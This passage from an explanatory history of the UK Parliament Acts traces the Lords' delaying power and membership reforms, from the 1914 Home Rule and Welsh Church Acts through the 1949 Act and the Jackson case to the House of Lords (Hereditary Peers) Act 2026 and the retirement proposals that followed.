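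MPs tabled large numbers of suggested amendments in 1914, but the government refused to find time for any of them. According to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, Asquith thought suggestions were suitable only for changes that had something like general agreement. He said a compromise on Ireland would need a separate amending bill. The government introduced one in the Lords in June, proposing to exclude part of Ulster for a time. The peers changed it in ways the government would not accept. The parties then met at Buckingham Palace from 21 to 24 July but failed to agree on how much of Ulster to exclude or for how long.

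The Lords therefore had more influence over the compromise than over the original bill. The government could pass Home Rule for the whole of Ireland without their consent, but passing the compromise without it would have taken another two years.

Britain entered the First World War on 4 August. Asquith abandoned the amending bill and sent the original for royal assent, together with a short bill suspending it for twelve months or until the end of the war, whichever was later.

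### What two years changed in Ireland

The resistance in Ulster began before the Lords voted on the bill. Unionists were forming local militias early in 1912, and in September more than 500,000 people signed pledges to defy Home Rule. The delay gave both sides time to organise and arm, though it did not cause the opposition.

In January 1913 the Unionists turned their militias into the Ulster Volunteer Force. Irish nationalists founded the Irish Volunteers in November, and both organisations later smuggled in weapons. In March 1914 many army officers at the Curragh, the main military camp in Ireland, said they would resign or accept dismissal if ordered to act against the Ulster Volunteers. The government cancelled its planned troop movements. Two months later it met the last conditions for passing the Home Rule bill without the Lords, but it could no longer be confident of enforcing it in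 Ulster.

The loss of the veto probably contributed to this as much as the delay did. In 1893 opponents of Home Rule could rely on the Lords to stop it. After 1911 they knew that a determined government could pass it in about two years, so they had good reason to prepare for resistance outside Parliament.

No general election took place before the war, so nobody can tell whether the delay turned the public against Home Rule, as Lansdowne had hoped. The threat of violence got Unionists an offer to exclude part of Ulster, which was not in the bill when the Lords first rejected it.

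The war directly caused the suspension, but if the Lords had passed the bill in January 1913, it would not still have been waiting in August 1914. An Irish parliament might then have been sitting before the war, or an armed conflict over Ulster might have started sooner. The evidence does not show which was more likely.

The government renewed the suspension repeatedly. An uprising in Dublin in 1916 and the 1918 election, in which the republican party Sinn Féin won most Irish seats, left little support for the limited self-government offered in 1912. Parliament repealed the Act in 1920 without bringing it into force and replaced it with a law that divided Ireland between two parliaments.

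### The Welsh Church Act and two other bills

The Welsh Church Act 1914 also passed under the Parliament Act. It ended the Church of England's status as the official church in Wales, where most people belonged to other Protestant churches and many resented paying tithes, a tax on land, to support it. The peers resisted it as they had resisted Home Rule, adjourning the debate in the third session. It received royal assent on the same day as the Home Rule Act, and the same short Act postponed both. Unlike Home Rule, it came into force, on 31 March 1920, because support for its purpose had survived the war.

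The government began the procedure with two more bills in these years. One, on alcohol licensing in Scotland, passed in its second session after the government made concessions to the Lords. The other, to stop people voting in more than one constituency, failed twice in the Lords, and the government did not bring it back a third time because war had broken out. The Lords could therefore use delay to win concessions, and a delayed bill could be dropped if circumstances changed.

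### The promise in the preamble

In the preamble to the Parliament Act, ministers declared that they intended to replace the House of Lords with a second chamber "constituted on a popular instead of hereditary basis". They added that they could not do this immediately and that a later law would have to define the new chamber's powers. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, had asked for this promise. It had no legal force, since it neither set a date nor required anyone to act, and no later Parliament has created such a chamber.

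The Liberals could have used the threat of new peers to force through a change to either the chamber's powers or its membership. They limited its powers first because a new chamber would have taken longer to design, and because a limit on the veto gave the Irish Nationalists what they wanted without any agreement on who should sit in the Lords.

The order also avoided a risk for the Commons. The peers' main weakness was that nobody had elected them. If ministers had replaced them with elected members but kept the veto, the new chamber could have blocked bills and claimed the voters' authority to do so.

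In 2011 the government proposed a largely elected chamber. It thought the Parliament Acts, which limit the powers of "the House of Lords", would still apply to the new chamber. Lord Goldsmith, a former Attorney General, and Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, gave evidence that they would not. If Goldsmith and Pannick were right, Parliament would have to write the limits on the new chamber into the law creating it, as the ministers of 1911 had expected.

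## Using the procedure to shorten the delay: 1949 and the Jackson case

In 1949 a Labour government cut the Lords' delaying power from two years to one. The peers voted against the bill, so the government passed it under the Parliament Act procedure, like any other bill the Lords had rejected. The government needed no new peers and no promise from the King. Some lawyers argued for decades that the change was invalid, until the country's highest court upheld it in 2005.

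### Why Labour wanted a shorter delay

Labour won 393 of the 640 Commons seats in 1945 on a programme that included nationalisation, the transfer of major industries to public ownership. Most peers were still Conservatives. According to Hood Phillips and Jackson's textbook, the source for the account of these years in the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005), Labour had promised not to let the Lords thwart the will of the people. But the party had not asked for a mandate to abolish or reform the chamber.

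Between 1945 and 1947 the peers passed the Labour government's nationalisation bills, suggesting technical changes and dropping any that the Commons refused. Ministers expected more resistance over iron and steel. The textbook says Labour had no mandate to nationalise that industry, but the party's 1945 manifesto had proposed it.

The government expected to reach the Iron and Steel Bill in the fourth year of the parliament, which was too late under the 1911 Act. The parliament had to end by the summer of 1950. A bill that had its Commons second reading after the summer of 1948 could not complete the Act's two-year delay by then, so the peers could hold it up until voters had elected a new Commons. With a one-year delay, the second reading could be as late as the summer of 1949.

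The government announced the plan in the King's Speech of 1947, which set out its programme for the session. Prime Minister Clement Attlee called the new Parliament Bill "a wise precautionary measure", according to UK Parliament. It was a precaution because the peers had not yet rejected any of the government's nationalisation bills.

### The talks of 1948

The Commons gave the Parliament Bill a second reading on 11 November 1947 and passed it on 10 December. Conservative peers objected that it did nothing about who sat in the Lords, that the country had shown no desire for it, and that it moved Britain closer to single-chamber government. The Lords debated the bill on four days in January and February 1948, then broke off so that the party leaders could negotiate.

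The leaders agreed to consider the chamber's membership and powers together, but the only power they would discuss was the power to delay bills. The Conservatives insisted on a delay of at least twelve months from a bill's third reading in the Commons. Labour would accept at most nine months from third reading or twelve months from second reading, whichever ended later.

These positions were very close. The Conservatives wanted a delay of 12 months from a bill's third reading in the Commons. Labour offered 12 months from second reading or nine months from third reading, whichever ended later. The proposals therefore differed by the time between the two readings, up to a maximum of three months. For the Parliament Bill itself, the difference was 29 days.

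The parties disagreed more seriously about the purpose of the delay. Labour thought it should give the Commons time to reconsider a bill in light of the peers' amendments. The Conservatives wanted voters to have time to learn about a disputed measure and form an opinion, though they did not insist on an election. Their position was a milder version of the third Marquess of Salisbury's doctrine. Three months would seldom have determined whether the public was informed, so the principle probably mattered more to both sides than the length of the delay.

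The talks failed, and the peers rejected the bill when they resumed the debate on 8 June 1948. By rejecting it, they lost Labour's offer of an alternative delay of nine months from third reading. The final Act set the delay only at one year from second reading. If MPs took eight months over a bill, the peers could now hold it up for about four months after its third reading instead of nine.

### Three rejections in eighteen months

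The bill had to meet the conditions it would relax, which meant three sessions and two years. The two years would end on 11 November 1949. With sessions of the usual length, the third session would have begun only around the end of that year, leaving little time before the next election. The government therefore held an extra session from 14 September to 25 October 1948 to consider the bill.

MPs gave the bill its second reading on 20 September and passed it the next day, just over a month before the session ended, as the 1911 Act required. The peers rejected it on 23 September. In the third session, the Commons passed it on 14 November 1949, three days after the two years had ended. The peers rejected it a third time on 29 November, and it received royal assent on 16 December.

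The *Parliament Act 1949* also applied retroactively, from the start of the session in which its own bill had been introduced, though not to that bill. The government could therefore have used the one-year rule to pass an Iron and Steel Bill introduced before the Act became law. Instead, it compromised with the peers and agreed not to appoint the corporation that was to run the industry until after the next election. This gave the peers much of what a two-year delay would have given them, a chance for voters to intervene.

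| | 1911 rule | 1949 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successive sessions in which the Commons must pass the bill | Three | Two |
| Rejections by the Lords | Three | Two |
| Minimum time between the first second reading in the Commons and the Commons' final vote to pass the bill | Two years | One year |
| Latest start if the bill is to finish within a five-year parliament | About the end of the third year | About the end of the fourth year |
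| Minimum time between the bill reaching the Lords and the end of each session | One month | One month |
| Did the Lords consent to the rule? | Yes, under the threat of new peers | No, they rejected it three times |

Halsbury warned in 1911 that the two-year delay would not be secure, and he was right. He had feared that a later government would repeat the threat to create peers, but it did not have to.

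### How much delay was left

The one-year period starts at the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session, as the two-year period did under the 1911 Act, so the delay after the Lords first reject a bill is usually less than a year. The dates of the Home Rule Bill show what would have happened if the 1949 rule had applied in 1912.

| Date | What happened to the Home Rule Bill | Position under the 1949 rule |
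|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1912 | First second reading in the Commons | The year begins |
| 30 January 1913 | First rejection by the Lords | Nearly nine months have gone |
| 9 May 1913 | Waiting for its second passage | The year ends |
| 7 July 1913 | The Commons passes it again | The Commons has met its conditions |
| 15 July 1913 | The Lords refuse it again | The bill can go for royal assent |

On this timetable the peers would have delayed the Home Rule bill for five and a half months after they first rejected it, instead of nearly twenty. It could have become law more than a year before the First World War.

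If the Lords reject a bill *r* months after its Commons second reading, MPs can pass it for the final time 12 − *r* months later. The Lords must then receive it at least a month before the session ends. They can therefore count on a delay of at least about 13 − *r* months from their first rejection, or six months if they rejected the bill in the seventh month. In 2000, a royal commission on Lords reform, chaired by Lord Wakeham, also found that a bill could become law within thirteen months of its Commons second reading. It described the effective delay as "a few months".

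### Doubts about the 1949 Act

In 1955 the lawyer William Wade argued that laws made without the Lords were delegated legislation, like ministers' rules, and not full Acts of Parliament. He reasoned that the monarch, Lords and Commons had together given the monarch and Commons a limited power to make law. Hood Phillips and another constitutional lawyer, Graham Zellick, concluded that the monarch and Commons could not use a delegated power to enlarge that same power, and that the 1949 Act was therefore invalid.

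Other lawyers replied that Parliament had created a second way of passing an Act, not a subordinate lawmaker. They could point to an 1878 case on the legislature of British India. Although an Act of the London Parliament had created that legislature, the judges held that it was not Parliament's agent or delegate when it acted within its powers.

Lord Donaldson, a former senior judge who agreed with Wade, tried to end the argument before it reached the courts. In December 2000 he introduced a bill to confirm the 1949 Act and everything done under it. In return, the Commons would have given up using the procedure to change the powers or membership of the Lords. Lord Goodhart, who opposed the bill, called it an attempt to recover powers the Lords had lost. He also noted that the Welsh Church Act of 1914, which passed without the Lords' consent, had removed the Welsh bishops from the chamber.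 If the procedure could not change the chamber's membership, those bishops would still be entitled to their seats.

The Lords passed Donaldson's bill, but it lapsed at the 2001 election. He had predicted that a bill on hunting would be the most likely cause of a court case.

### The Hunting Act and the challenge to it

The Hunting Act 2004 made it a crime to hunt wild mammals with dogs, except in limited circumstances. Its main target was fox-hunting. In its 2001 manifesto, Labour had promised MPs a free vote on hunting, and a large majority of MPs supported a ban. The Lords would not accept a ban, and the bill received royal assent without their consent on 18 November 2004.

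John Jackson, the chairman of a rural campaign group called the Countryside Alliance, challenged the Act in court with two other members. They did not ask the judges to consider whether hunting was right or wrong. They argued as follows:

1. An ordinary Act needs the consent of the monarch, the Lords and the Commons.
2. The 1911 Act allowed the monarch and Commons to make laws by themselves if they met certain conditions. These laws owe their force to the 1911 Act, and their opening words have to say so. They are therefore delegated legislation.
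3. Someone who holds a delegated power cannot enlarge it or relax its conditions, unless the Act that granted it expressly allows this.
4. The 1911 Act contains no such permission.
5. The 1949 Act relaxed the conditions without the Lords' consent, so it was invalid.
6. The Hunting Act met only the conditions of 1949, so it was invalid too.

The courts first had to decide whether they could hear the case, since British judges do not strike down Acts of Parliament. The 1911 Act also forbids them to question the Speaker's certificate that the Commons has followed the procedure. Jackson and his colleagues disputed whether the shorter procedure was law, not whether the certificate was valid. Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the final appeal, accepted that judges could decide this because the official record showed that the Lords had not passed either Act. He also thought that somebody had to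 settle the point and that Parliament could not do so itself. The government did not object to the courts hearing the case. Gravells (2006), in *The United Kingdom Parliament Acts*, regards this reasoning as at least as practical as it is legal.

### The Court of Appeal's middle position

The first court rejected the challenge on the wording of the 1911 Act. In February 2005, the Court of Appeal also rejected it, but for a different reason. It held that the Commons could use the procedure to make "relatively modest" changes to the 1911 Act, but not to alter the basic relationship between the two chambers. The court considered shortening the delay a modest change because the Lords could still delay bills and the Commons could still eventually overrule them.

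Under this test, the Commons probably could not have abolished the Lords by itself. But neither side in the case had proposed the test, and neither defended it in the final appeal.

### What the Law Lords decided

Jackson and his colleagues then appealed to the Law Lords, who formed the country's highest court until 2009. Nine of them heard the case instead of the usual five, and on 13 October 2005 they unanimously upheld both Acts. Lord Bingham gave the fullest explanation in the House of Lords judgment *Jackson and others (Appellants) v. Her Majesty's Attorney General (Respondent)* (2005), which lawyers usually call *R (Jackson) v Attorney General*.

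Bingham rejected the idea of delegation partly because of the 1911 Act's wording. Under the Act, a bill that meets the conditions shall "become an Act of Parliament", a phrase that lawyers use only for full Acts. The Commons resolution of 1910 on which the section was based had said only that such a bill would "become Law". Bingham inferred that the drafters had changed the phrase to rule out the argument that Jackson was making.

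He also held that Parliament passed the 1911 Act to restrict the Lords, not to delegate power to a subordinate body. This was clearest with money bills, because the Commons had controlled taxation by convention long before 1911 and did not need that control delegated to it.

That left the question of whether the procedure could change the 1911 Act itself. The Act applied to "any Public Bill" apart from the stated exceptions, and Bingham saw no reason to add another. In April 1911 MPs had voted down amendments to protect the monarchy, the right to vote, the composition of the Lords and the independence of judges, and another to exclude any bill "for modifying this Act". At the 1910 conference the Liberals had been willing to protect the Act that would embody a settlement, but the conference failed and their bill never included that protection.

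The historical evidence was mixed. Hood Phillips and Jackson's textbook notes that peers proposed the special opening words for laws passed without the Lords, and that those peers did not want the procedure used to weaken the chamber further. But the peers could have secured an express ban only if the Commons had accepted one. In June 1911 a peer proposed an amendment to prevent any later bill from shortening the two-year delay, then withdrew it. The peers did persuade MPs, on 8 August 1911, to exclude bills extending a parliament's life, which shows that the two chambers could write an exception when they agreed on one.

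Baroness Hale instead explained the result by saying that Parliament had redesigned itself for certain purposes in 1911, and that the redesigned Parliament had changed the design again in 1949. Lord Hope gave weight to the fact that governments of both main parties had used the 1949 timetable before the Hunting Act, and that both chambers had treated the resulting laws as valid.

Gravells thinks that laws passed without the Lords have features of both full Acts and delegated legislation. He calls the 1911 Act's description of them as Acts of Parliament "self-serving". That criticism is weaker because all three parts of Parliament agreed to the description when they passed the 1911 Act, although the Lords consented under pressure.

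The Law Lords also rejected the Court of Appeal's test. The Liberals had wanted the 1911 Act in order to pass Home Rule, which was a fundamental constitutional change, so a procedure that excluded such changes would have defeated its main purpose. Bingham added that the test was too vague and would force the Speaker to decide how important a change was. He also considered the effect of the 1949 Act "substantial and significant" rather than modest.

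### Remarks that did not decide the case

Later courts must follow the reasoning on which a judgment depends, but they can depart from a judge's other remarks, though they may find them persuasive. The Jackson ruling established that laws passed under the procedure are full Acts, and that the Commons could use it to shorten the delay. The judges did not have to decide whether the Commons could also use it to extend its own term or abolish the Lords, but several of them discussed it.

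The first of these possibilities would take two steps. MPs would use the procedure to delete the exception for bills that extend a parliament, and then use it again to postpone the election. Lord Nicholls thought this would be unlawful, because an express ban on doing something in one step implies a ban on doing it in two. Lord Hope and Lord Carswell agreed. Lord Bingham thought it would be lawful, though he considered the question academic. He reasoned that nothing in the 1911 Act protected the exception, and he doubted that anyone in 1911 had intended a deadlock over it to end in the creation of peers. Lord Rodger wanted to hear full argument before deciding, and Lord Brown would not approve such a use in advance.

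The Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, had told the court that ministers might use the procedure to change the composition of the Lords. Lord Steyn thought the same logic would let them abolish the chamber altogether. "Strict legalism" might support this, he said, but he was "deeply troubled" by it. Brown refused to endorse abolition in advance. Carswell suspected, "very tentatively", that the procedure had some limit, though he could not say where it lay. But Hale thought the Commons could use it for any constitutional change except the one the Act excluded.

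Steyn and Hope also questioned parliamentary sovereignty, the principle that Parliament can make or repeal any law and that no court can set an Act aside. Any exception to this principle would limit Parliament even when both chambers agreed. Steyn argued that judges had created the principle and might have to qualify it if Parliament tried to abolish the courts' power to review government decisions. Hope said that sovereignty was no longer absolute, if it ever had been. Hale thought courts might reject an attempt to put the government beyond all legal scrutiny, but she regarded the limits on Parliament as mostly political and diplomatic.

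Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give these remarks. Twomey (2006), in *Implied limitations on legislative power in the United Kingdom*, reads the judgments as accepting that Parliament's power has implied limits. Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, denies that the examples Steyn and Hope gave show any legal limit. One was the 1998 Act that created the Scottish Parliament, which expressly preserved the London Parliament's power to make laws for Scotland. Another was the Act that gave effect to European law in Britain. Ekins argued that Parliament remained free to override that Act, and Parliament did repeal it when Britain left the European Union in 2020. Ekins is more convincing on these two examples, but we can't infer from either what judges would do if Parliament tried to abolish their power of review.

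### A bypass that can amend itself

The 1911 Act created a way to bypass the Lords and listed the bills that could not use it, but the list did not include bills to change the bypass itself. The Commons could therefore use the bypass to shorten the Lords' delay. On the reasoning that decided Jackson, it could do so again and cut the one-year delay to a month. Carswell mentioned such a cut but thought it so unlikely as to be "purely theoretical".

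The items on the list are not entirely safe either. If Bingham was right about the two-step method, the Lords could delay a longer parliament for more time than they can delay other bills, but they could not block it, because MPs could delete the exception first. The veto is secure if Nicholls was right, but only because judges would add a rule the Act does not state.

Wakeham's commission proposed to remove the weakness by adding words to the 1911 Act that would exclude any bill "to amend this Act" from the procedure. This would protect the exceptions as well as the delay. The Commons could not delete the new words alone, because a bill to do so would itself amend the Act. The government replied in 2001 that it would leave the Parliament Acts as they were.

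Parliament could still repeal such a clause with the consent of both chambers. A government that could not win the Lords' consent would have to accept their veto or, as Bingham noted, ask the monarch to create enough new peers to change the result. The clause would therefore protect the Lords from a hostile Commons only if ministers could not control who joined the chamber.

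## Removing the hereditary members: 1958 to 2026

A separate series of Acts changed who sat in the House of Lords. The first came in 1958, and the last ended the right to sit by inheritance on 29 April 2026. None of them shortened the one year for which the Lords could delay a bill. The Lords consented to all of these Acts, whereas they had voted three times against the Parliament Act 1949. When governments wanted to expel hereditary members, in 1999 and 2026, they won the Lords' consent by letting some of those members stay.

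### Life peers and the right to give up a title

Until 1958, apart from the law lords and bishops, the monarch could add a member to the Lords only by creating a hereditary title. In 1856 Queen Victoria tried to give a judge, Lord Wensleydale, a seat for life, but the peers refused to let him take it. The rule became a problem after 1945, because Labour had too few peers to keep up a regular opposition and many of its supporters would not accept a title that their descendants would inherit.

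Harold Macmillan's Conservative government introduced the Life Peerages Act 1958, which allowed the monarch, on ministers' advice, to give men or women a title and a seat in the Lords for life. The first list, in July 1958, named ten men and four women. No woman had sat in the Lords before. Labour MPs opposed the bill, partly because they thought better members would give an undemocratic chamber more standing.

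The Act set no limit on the number of life peers. Ministers could therefore still create peers in large numbers, as Asquith had threatened to do in 1911, and they could now do so more freely because a life peer's seat did not pass to an heir. After 1964 prime ministers almost stopped recommending hereditary titles. By 1999 the chamber had about 545 life members, including the law lords, but no Act had yet removed any hereditary peers.

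The Peerage Act 1963 let anyone who inherited a title avoid sitting in the Lords by giving it up for life, normally within a year of inheriting it, without affecting the next heir. Tony Benn, a Labour MP, had lost his seat in the Commons when his father died in 1960 and he became Viscount Stansgate. He won the resulting by-election, but an election court gave the seat to the Conservative runner-up. The government had meant the Act to take effect at the next general election, but the Lords amended the bill so that it applied at once. Benn gave up his title the day the bill became law. Three months later the Earl of Home gave up his to lead the government from the Commons.

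The 1963 Act also admitted women who held hereditary titles, and all Scottish peers instead of only an elected few. It therefore increased the number of people who could sit in the Lords by inheritance.

### The bill of 1968 to 1969

Harold Wilson's Labour government tried to redesign the whole chamber. Its scheme came largely out of talks with the other parties and divided members into those who could vote and those who could only speak.

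- Life peers, and hereditary peers who were the first holders of their titles, could vote if they attended at least a third of sittings and were under 72 at the start of a parliament.
- Peers who had inherited their titles could stay for life but not vote, and their heirs would have no seat.
- The government of the day would have a majority among the voting members who belonged to a party, but not among all voting members.
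- The number of bishops would fall from 26 to 16.
- The delaying power would fall from one year to six months.

The Lords approved the plan by 251 votes to 56 in November 1968, and the bill passed its second reading in the Commons by 285 to 135 the following February. It failed in committee, where backbench MPs from the left and right worked together against it.

Michael Foot, on the left of the Labour Party, and Enoch Powell, on the right of the Conservative Party, both preferred the existing House of Lords to Wilson's version. Foot wanted to abolish the Lords. He objected that under Wilson's plan the prime minister would in effect choose the voting members, and that a more respectable chamber would be readier to obstruct a Labour government. Powell defended the existing House because he thought its authority came from long acceptance, which a chamber of nominees would lack.

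Commons rules made their task easier. By convention, a bill of constitutional importance goes to a committee of the whole House, where any MP can speak and propose amendments. The government could set a timetable only by winning a vote, and it could not rely on its own backbenchers or on Conservative help. After more than two months the committee had approved only a handful of clauses. Wilson dropped the bill in April 1969 to make time for other legislation.

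### The House of Lords Act 1999

Tony Blair's Labour Party avoided this problem by splitting reform into two stages. Its 1997 manifesto promised to end the right of hereditary peers to sit and vote as "an initial, self-contained reform, not dependent on further reform in the future". A second stage would make the chamber more democratic, and Blair appointed Lord Wakeham's royal commission to suggest how. MPs who disagreed about the ideal second chamber could still vote together for the first stage.

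William Hague, the Conservative leader, refused to support stage one until he had seen stage two. He accused Blair of wanting "a house of cronies". That was a fair description of what stage one alone would produce, because without the hereditary peers nearly all the members would owe their seats to a prime minister.

Labour had a huge majority in the Commons but feared a long fight in the Lords, according to the Politics.co.uk article *House of Lords Act 1999*. About 300 hereditary peers were Conservatives, and about 20 were Labour. The hereditary peers could have delayed the bill removing them only until about the spring of 2000, when the Parliament Act would have allowed the Commons to pass it alone. But they could have disrupted the government's other bills in the meantime, because the Lords has no timetable that cuts off debate.

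Ministers negotiated with Viscount Cranborne, who led the Conservative peers and was a descendant of the third Marquess of Salisbury. The shadow cabinet rejected the proposed deal, but Cranborne kept talking to Blair's office without telling Hague. Hague found out and exposed the talks in the Commons on 2 December 1998, hoping to embarrass Blair. Blair replied that even Conservative peers were prepared to accept change when their leader was not. Hague then put his case to the Conservative peers, but they backed the deal by 80 votes to 20. He dismissed Cranborne.

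Under the deal, 92 hereditary peers would stay.

| Members who stayed | Number | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 42 | Conservative hereditary peers |
| Crossbenchers, who belong to no party | 28 | Crossbench hereditary peers |
| Liberal Democrats | 3 | Liberal Democrat hereditary peers |
| Labour | 2 | Labour hereditary peers |
| Deputy speakers and committee chairs | 15 | The whole House |
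| The Earl Marshal and the Lord Great Chamberlain | 2 | Nobody, since they sat because of their ceremonial offices |

The first four groups made up 75 seats, about one for every ten hereditary peers. Ministers added the exception only after the bill had reached the Lords, which gave the peers a reason not to block it. If they had, the Commons could have used the Parliament Act procedure to pass the original text, which had no exception. The peers accepted the bill by 221 votes to 81 in October.

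The House of Lords Act 1999 became law on 11 November and removed 667 hereditary peers that day. A few, including Cranborne, returned almost immediately with life peerages. The Conservatives lost the dominance they had held since the nineteenth century, and the remaining members were more willing to defeat governments of either party.

### How the exception lasted 26 years

Both sides described the arrangement as temporary. Lord Irvine, Blair's Lord Chancellor, promised that the remaining hereditary peers would leave only when stage two of the reform took place. The Conservatives saw the 92 as a guarantee that Labour would complete the reform. Labour could later argue that the promise had lapsed, but as long as a government hoped to replace the whole chamber, it had little reason to spend time removing 92 members.

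The Act also required the House to fill their places. Until November 2002, the runner-up in the 1999 vote took any seat that fell vacant. After that, the House held by-elections in which only holders of hereditary titles could stand. For most seats, only the hereditary peers in the same party group could vote. In 2016, seven candidates stood for a Liberal Democrat vacancy, and only three peers could vote. All three chose Viscount Thurso, who had lost his inherited seat in 1999 and had since served as an MP.

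Gordon Brown's Labour government tried to end the by-elections in a 2009 bill, but dropped that part to get the rest of the bill through before the 2010 election. From 2016 Lord Grocott, a Labour peer, introduced several bills that would have let the hereditary seats disappear as their holders died or retired. Many peers supported him, but a few opponents proposed so many amendments that the bills ran out of time.

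### Why Parliament did not agree on an elected chamber

Stage two would have replaced the Lords with the kind of chamber ministers had promised in the preamble to the 1911 Act. Both Houses voted in February 2003, and again in March 2007, on options ranging from a fully appointed chamber to a fully elected one.

| Option | Commons 2003 | Lords 2003 | Commons 2007 | Lords 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
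| Fully appointed | 245–323 | 335–110 | 196–375 | 361–121 |
| 80 per cent elected | 281–284 | 93–338 | 305–267 | 114–336 |
| Fully elected | 272–289 | 106–329 | 337–224 | 122–326 |

*Votes in favour are given first.*

In 2003 the Commons rejected every option for reforming the Lords. MPs voted yes or no on each option in turn, so supporters of a fully elected chamber could help to defeat a mostly elected one, and vice versa. The 172 MPs who voted for abolition had no reason to support either. Blair had also said a few days earlier that he preferred an appointed House because he thought a mixed one would not work. The option of an 80 per cent elected House would have passed if two of its opponents had voted for it.

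In 2007 the Commons supported both a mostly elected and a fully elected chamber. Full election won the larger majority, but the vote probably overstated its support, since some MPs who opposed any elections chose the most radical option hoping to make the plan unworkable. A week later the peers again chose a fully appointed House by about three to one. All these votes were advisory. Ministers published another plan in 2008 but introduced no bill to enact it before they lost the 2010 election.

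The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in 2010 made the next attempt. Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat deputy prime minister, introduced a bill in June 2012 for a chamber of about 450 members. Voters would elect 360 of them for single terms of fifteen years, with a third of the seats up for election every five years. The Commons gave the bill a second reading on 10 July by 462 votes to 124.

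Despite that majority, the government had the same weakness that had defeated Wilson. Ninety-one Conservative MPs voted against the bill, many arguing that elected members of a second chamber would claim their own mandate and challenge the Commons. Labour supported the principle but would not agree to limit the time for debate. The government withdrew its timetable motion because it expected to lose the vote. Without a timetable, the bill's opponents could have talked for months. Clegg abandoned the bill on 6 August.

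The bills of 1969 and 2012 never reached the Lords because neither got through the Commons. MPs could agree that nobody should inherit a seat in Parliament, but many did not want an elected upper house that could rival the Commons, and those who did could not agree on its design.

A smaller change succeeded in 2014. It let members of the Lords resign and removed any who never attended during a session of six months or longer.

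### The Act of 2026

Labour returned to the two-stage approach in 2024. Its election manifesto promised to remove the remaining hereditary peers as "an immediate modernisation", as quoted in *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026) by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Keir Starmer's government introduced the bill on 5 September 2024, two months after winning the election. The House had already suspended by-elections.

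The bill took eighteen months to become law. Opponents argued that it broke the promise of 1999, since stage two had still not happened. Conservative peers also used delaying tactics, as a Labour member complained in June 2025. The following month the Lords amended the bill to end the by-elections but let the existing hereditary members stay until they died or retired. The Commons rejected that change.

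Other peers wanted the bill to do more. During the July debates Lord Burns, a crossbencher, pressed for a limit on the size of the House, as Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025) records. He welcomed the government's offer of a committee on retirement and attendance but pointed out that the committee's topics did not include size. In *What comes next?*, Karsunke (2026) thinks ministers kept the bill narrow because Lords reform was not a high priority and removing the hereditary peers alone had already taken so much effort.

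The two sides reached a compromise before the bill's final stage on 10 March 2026. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House, told peers that the Conservative opposition relied on the experience of hereditary members, particularly on its front bench. The government would therefore give the Conservatives and the crossbenchers an agreed number of life peerages. The parties would choose whom to nominate and could pick people from outside the House.

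Neither side had much to gain from another year of conflict. The bill had received its second reading in the Commons in October 2024, more than a year earlier. If the peers had rejected it, MPs could have passed it again soon after the next session opened in May 2026, and the Lords could not have held it up beyond the end of that session. The peers obtained seats for life in return for giving up the short delay they could still impose.

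The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* received royal assent on 18 March. Its main clause deletes the section of the 1999 Act that had protected the 92 hereditary members. Its opening words record the consent of the Lords, unlike those of the Parliament Act 1949. The Act also lets a representative submit the resignation of a member who is no longer capable of doing so, a change the peers had asked for. The removal took effect when the session ended on 29 April.

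Because the by-elections had stopped, only 85 of the 92 seats were still filled on 10 March. All 85 members were men, aged 39 to 95. According to the House of Lords Library, four retired and one died before the end of the session, 29 received life peerages, and the other 51 left on 29 April.

| Party or group | Hereditary members on 10 March 2026 | Received a life peerage |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44 | 15 |
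| Crossbench | 31 | 10 |
| Labour | 4 | 2 |
| Liberal Democrat | 4 | 2 |
| Non-affiliated | 2 | 0 |

About a third of the hereditary members kept a place in the chamber, though they could not pass it on. They included the Labour peer Viscount Stansgate, who inherited the title his father, Tony Benn, gave up in 1963. The government announced three of the 29 peerages in December 2025 and the rest on 12 May 2026.

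The first expulsion was much larger than the second. Hereditary peers made up more than half the House in 1999. By early 2026 they made up about 10 per cent, according to Full Fact, a figure that implies a House of around 850 members.

| Type of member | October 1999 | March 2000 | 10 March 2026 | After the 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hereditary peers | 759 | 92 | 85 | 0 |
| Life peers, including law lords until 2009 | about 545 | about 550 | about 740 | about 770 |
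| Bishops | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 1,330 | 669 | about 850 | about 800 |

The figures for 2026 are estimates. The last column adds the 29 new life peerages to the earlier number and excludes other arrivals and departures.

### Retirement and attendance

Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised to make members retire at the end of the parliament in which they reached 80 and take a larger part in the House's work. In December 2025 the Lords set up a committee to consider both ideas. Its remit, according to UK Parliament's *Retirement and Participation Committee*, included finding ways to introduce the rules without an Act.

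In its report of 15 July 2026, the committee proposed a retirement age of 85 from 8 July 2029, falling by one year annually to 80. It wanted to avoid losing too many experienced members at once, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a mandatory retirement age* (2026). In September the Lords authorities answered a question about how the proposal would affect existing members other than the bishops, who have their own retirement age. The totals below come from the party figures in UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026).

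| Year beginning 8 July | Retirement age | Existing members who would leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 85 | 147 |
| 2030 | 84 | 49 |
| 2031 | 83 | 54 |
| 2032 | 82 | 49 |
| 2033 | 81 | 54 |

If the retirement age were 80 from the start, 250 members would leave in July 2029, including 72 from Labour, 68 crossbenchers and 63 Conservatives. Labour, the governing party, would lose slightly more members than the Conservatives, whereas the members removed by the 1999 Act were overwhelmingly Conservatives and crossbenchers. This more even split should make agreement easier. Some peers, including Labour peers, still objected that people who joined in their seventies would have too little time in the House.

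The committee recommended that members attend at least 20 per cent of sitting days, averaged over two sessions. The existing rule requires them to attend once a session, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new participation requirement* (2026). The government replied to the committee on 26 November 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the Retirement and Participation Committee's Report* (2026).

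*Calling time on hereditary peers? (Pt 6)* (Parpworth, 2026) lists the role of the bishops among the issues that peers raised during the debates on the 2026 Act but that the Act did not address.

### Burnham's senate and its critics

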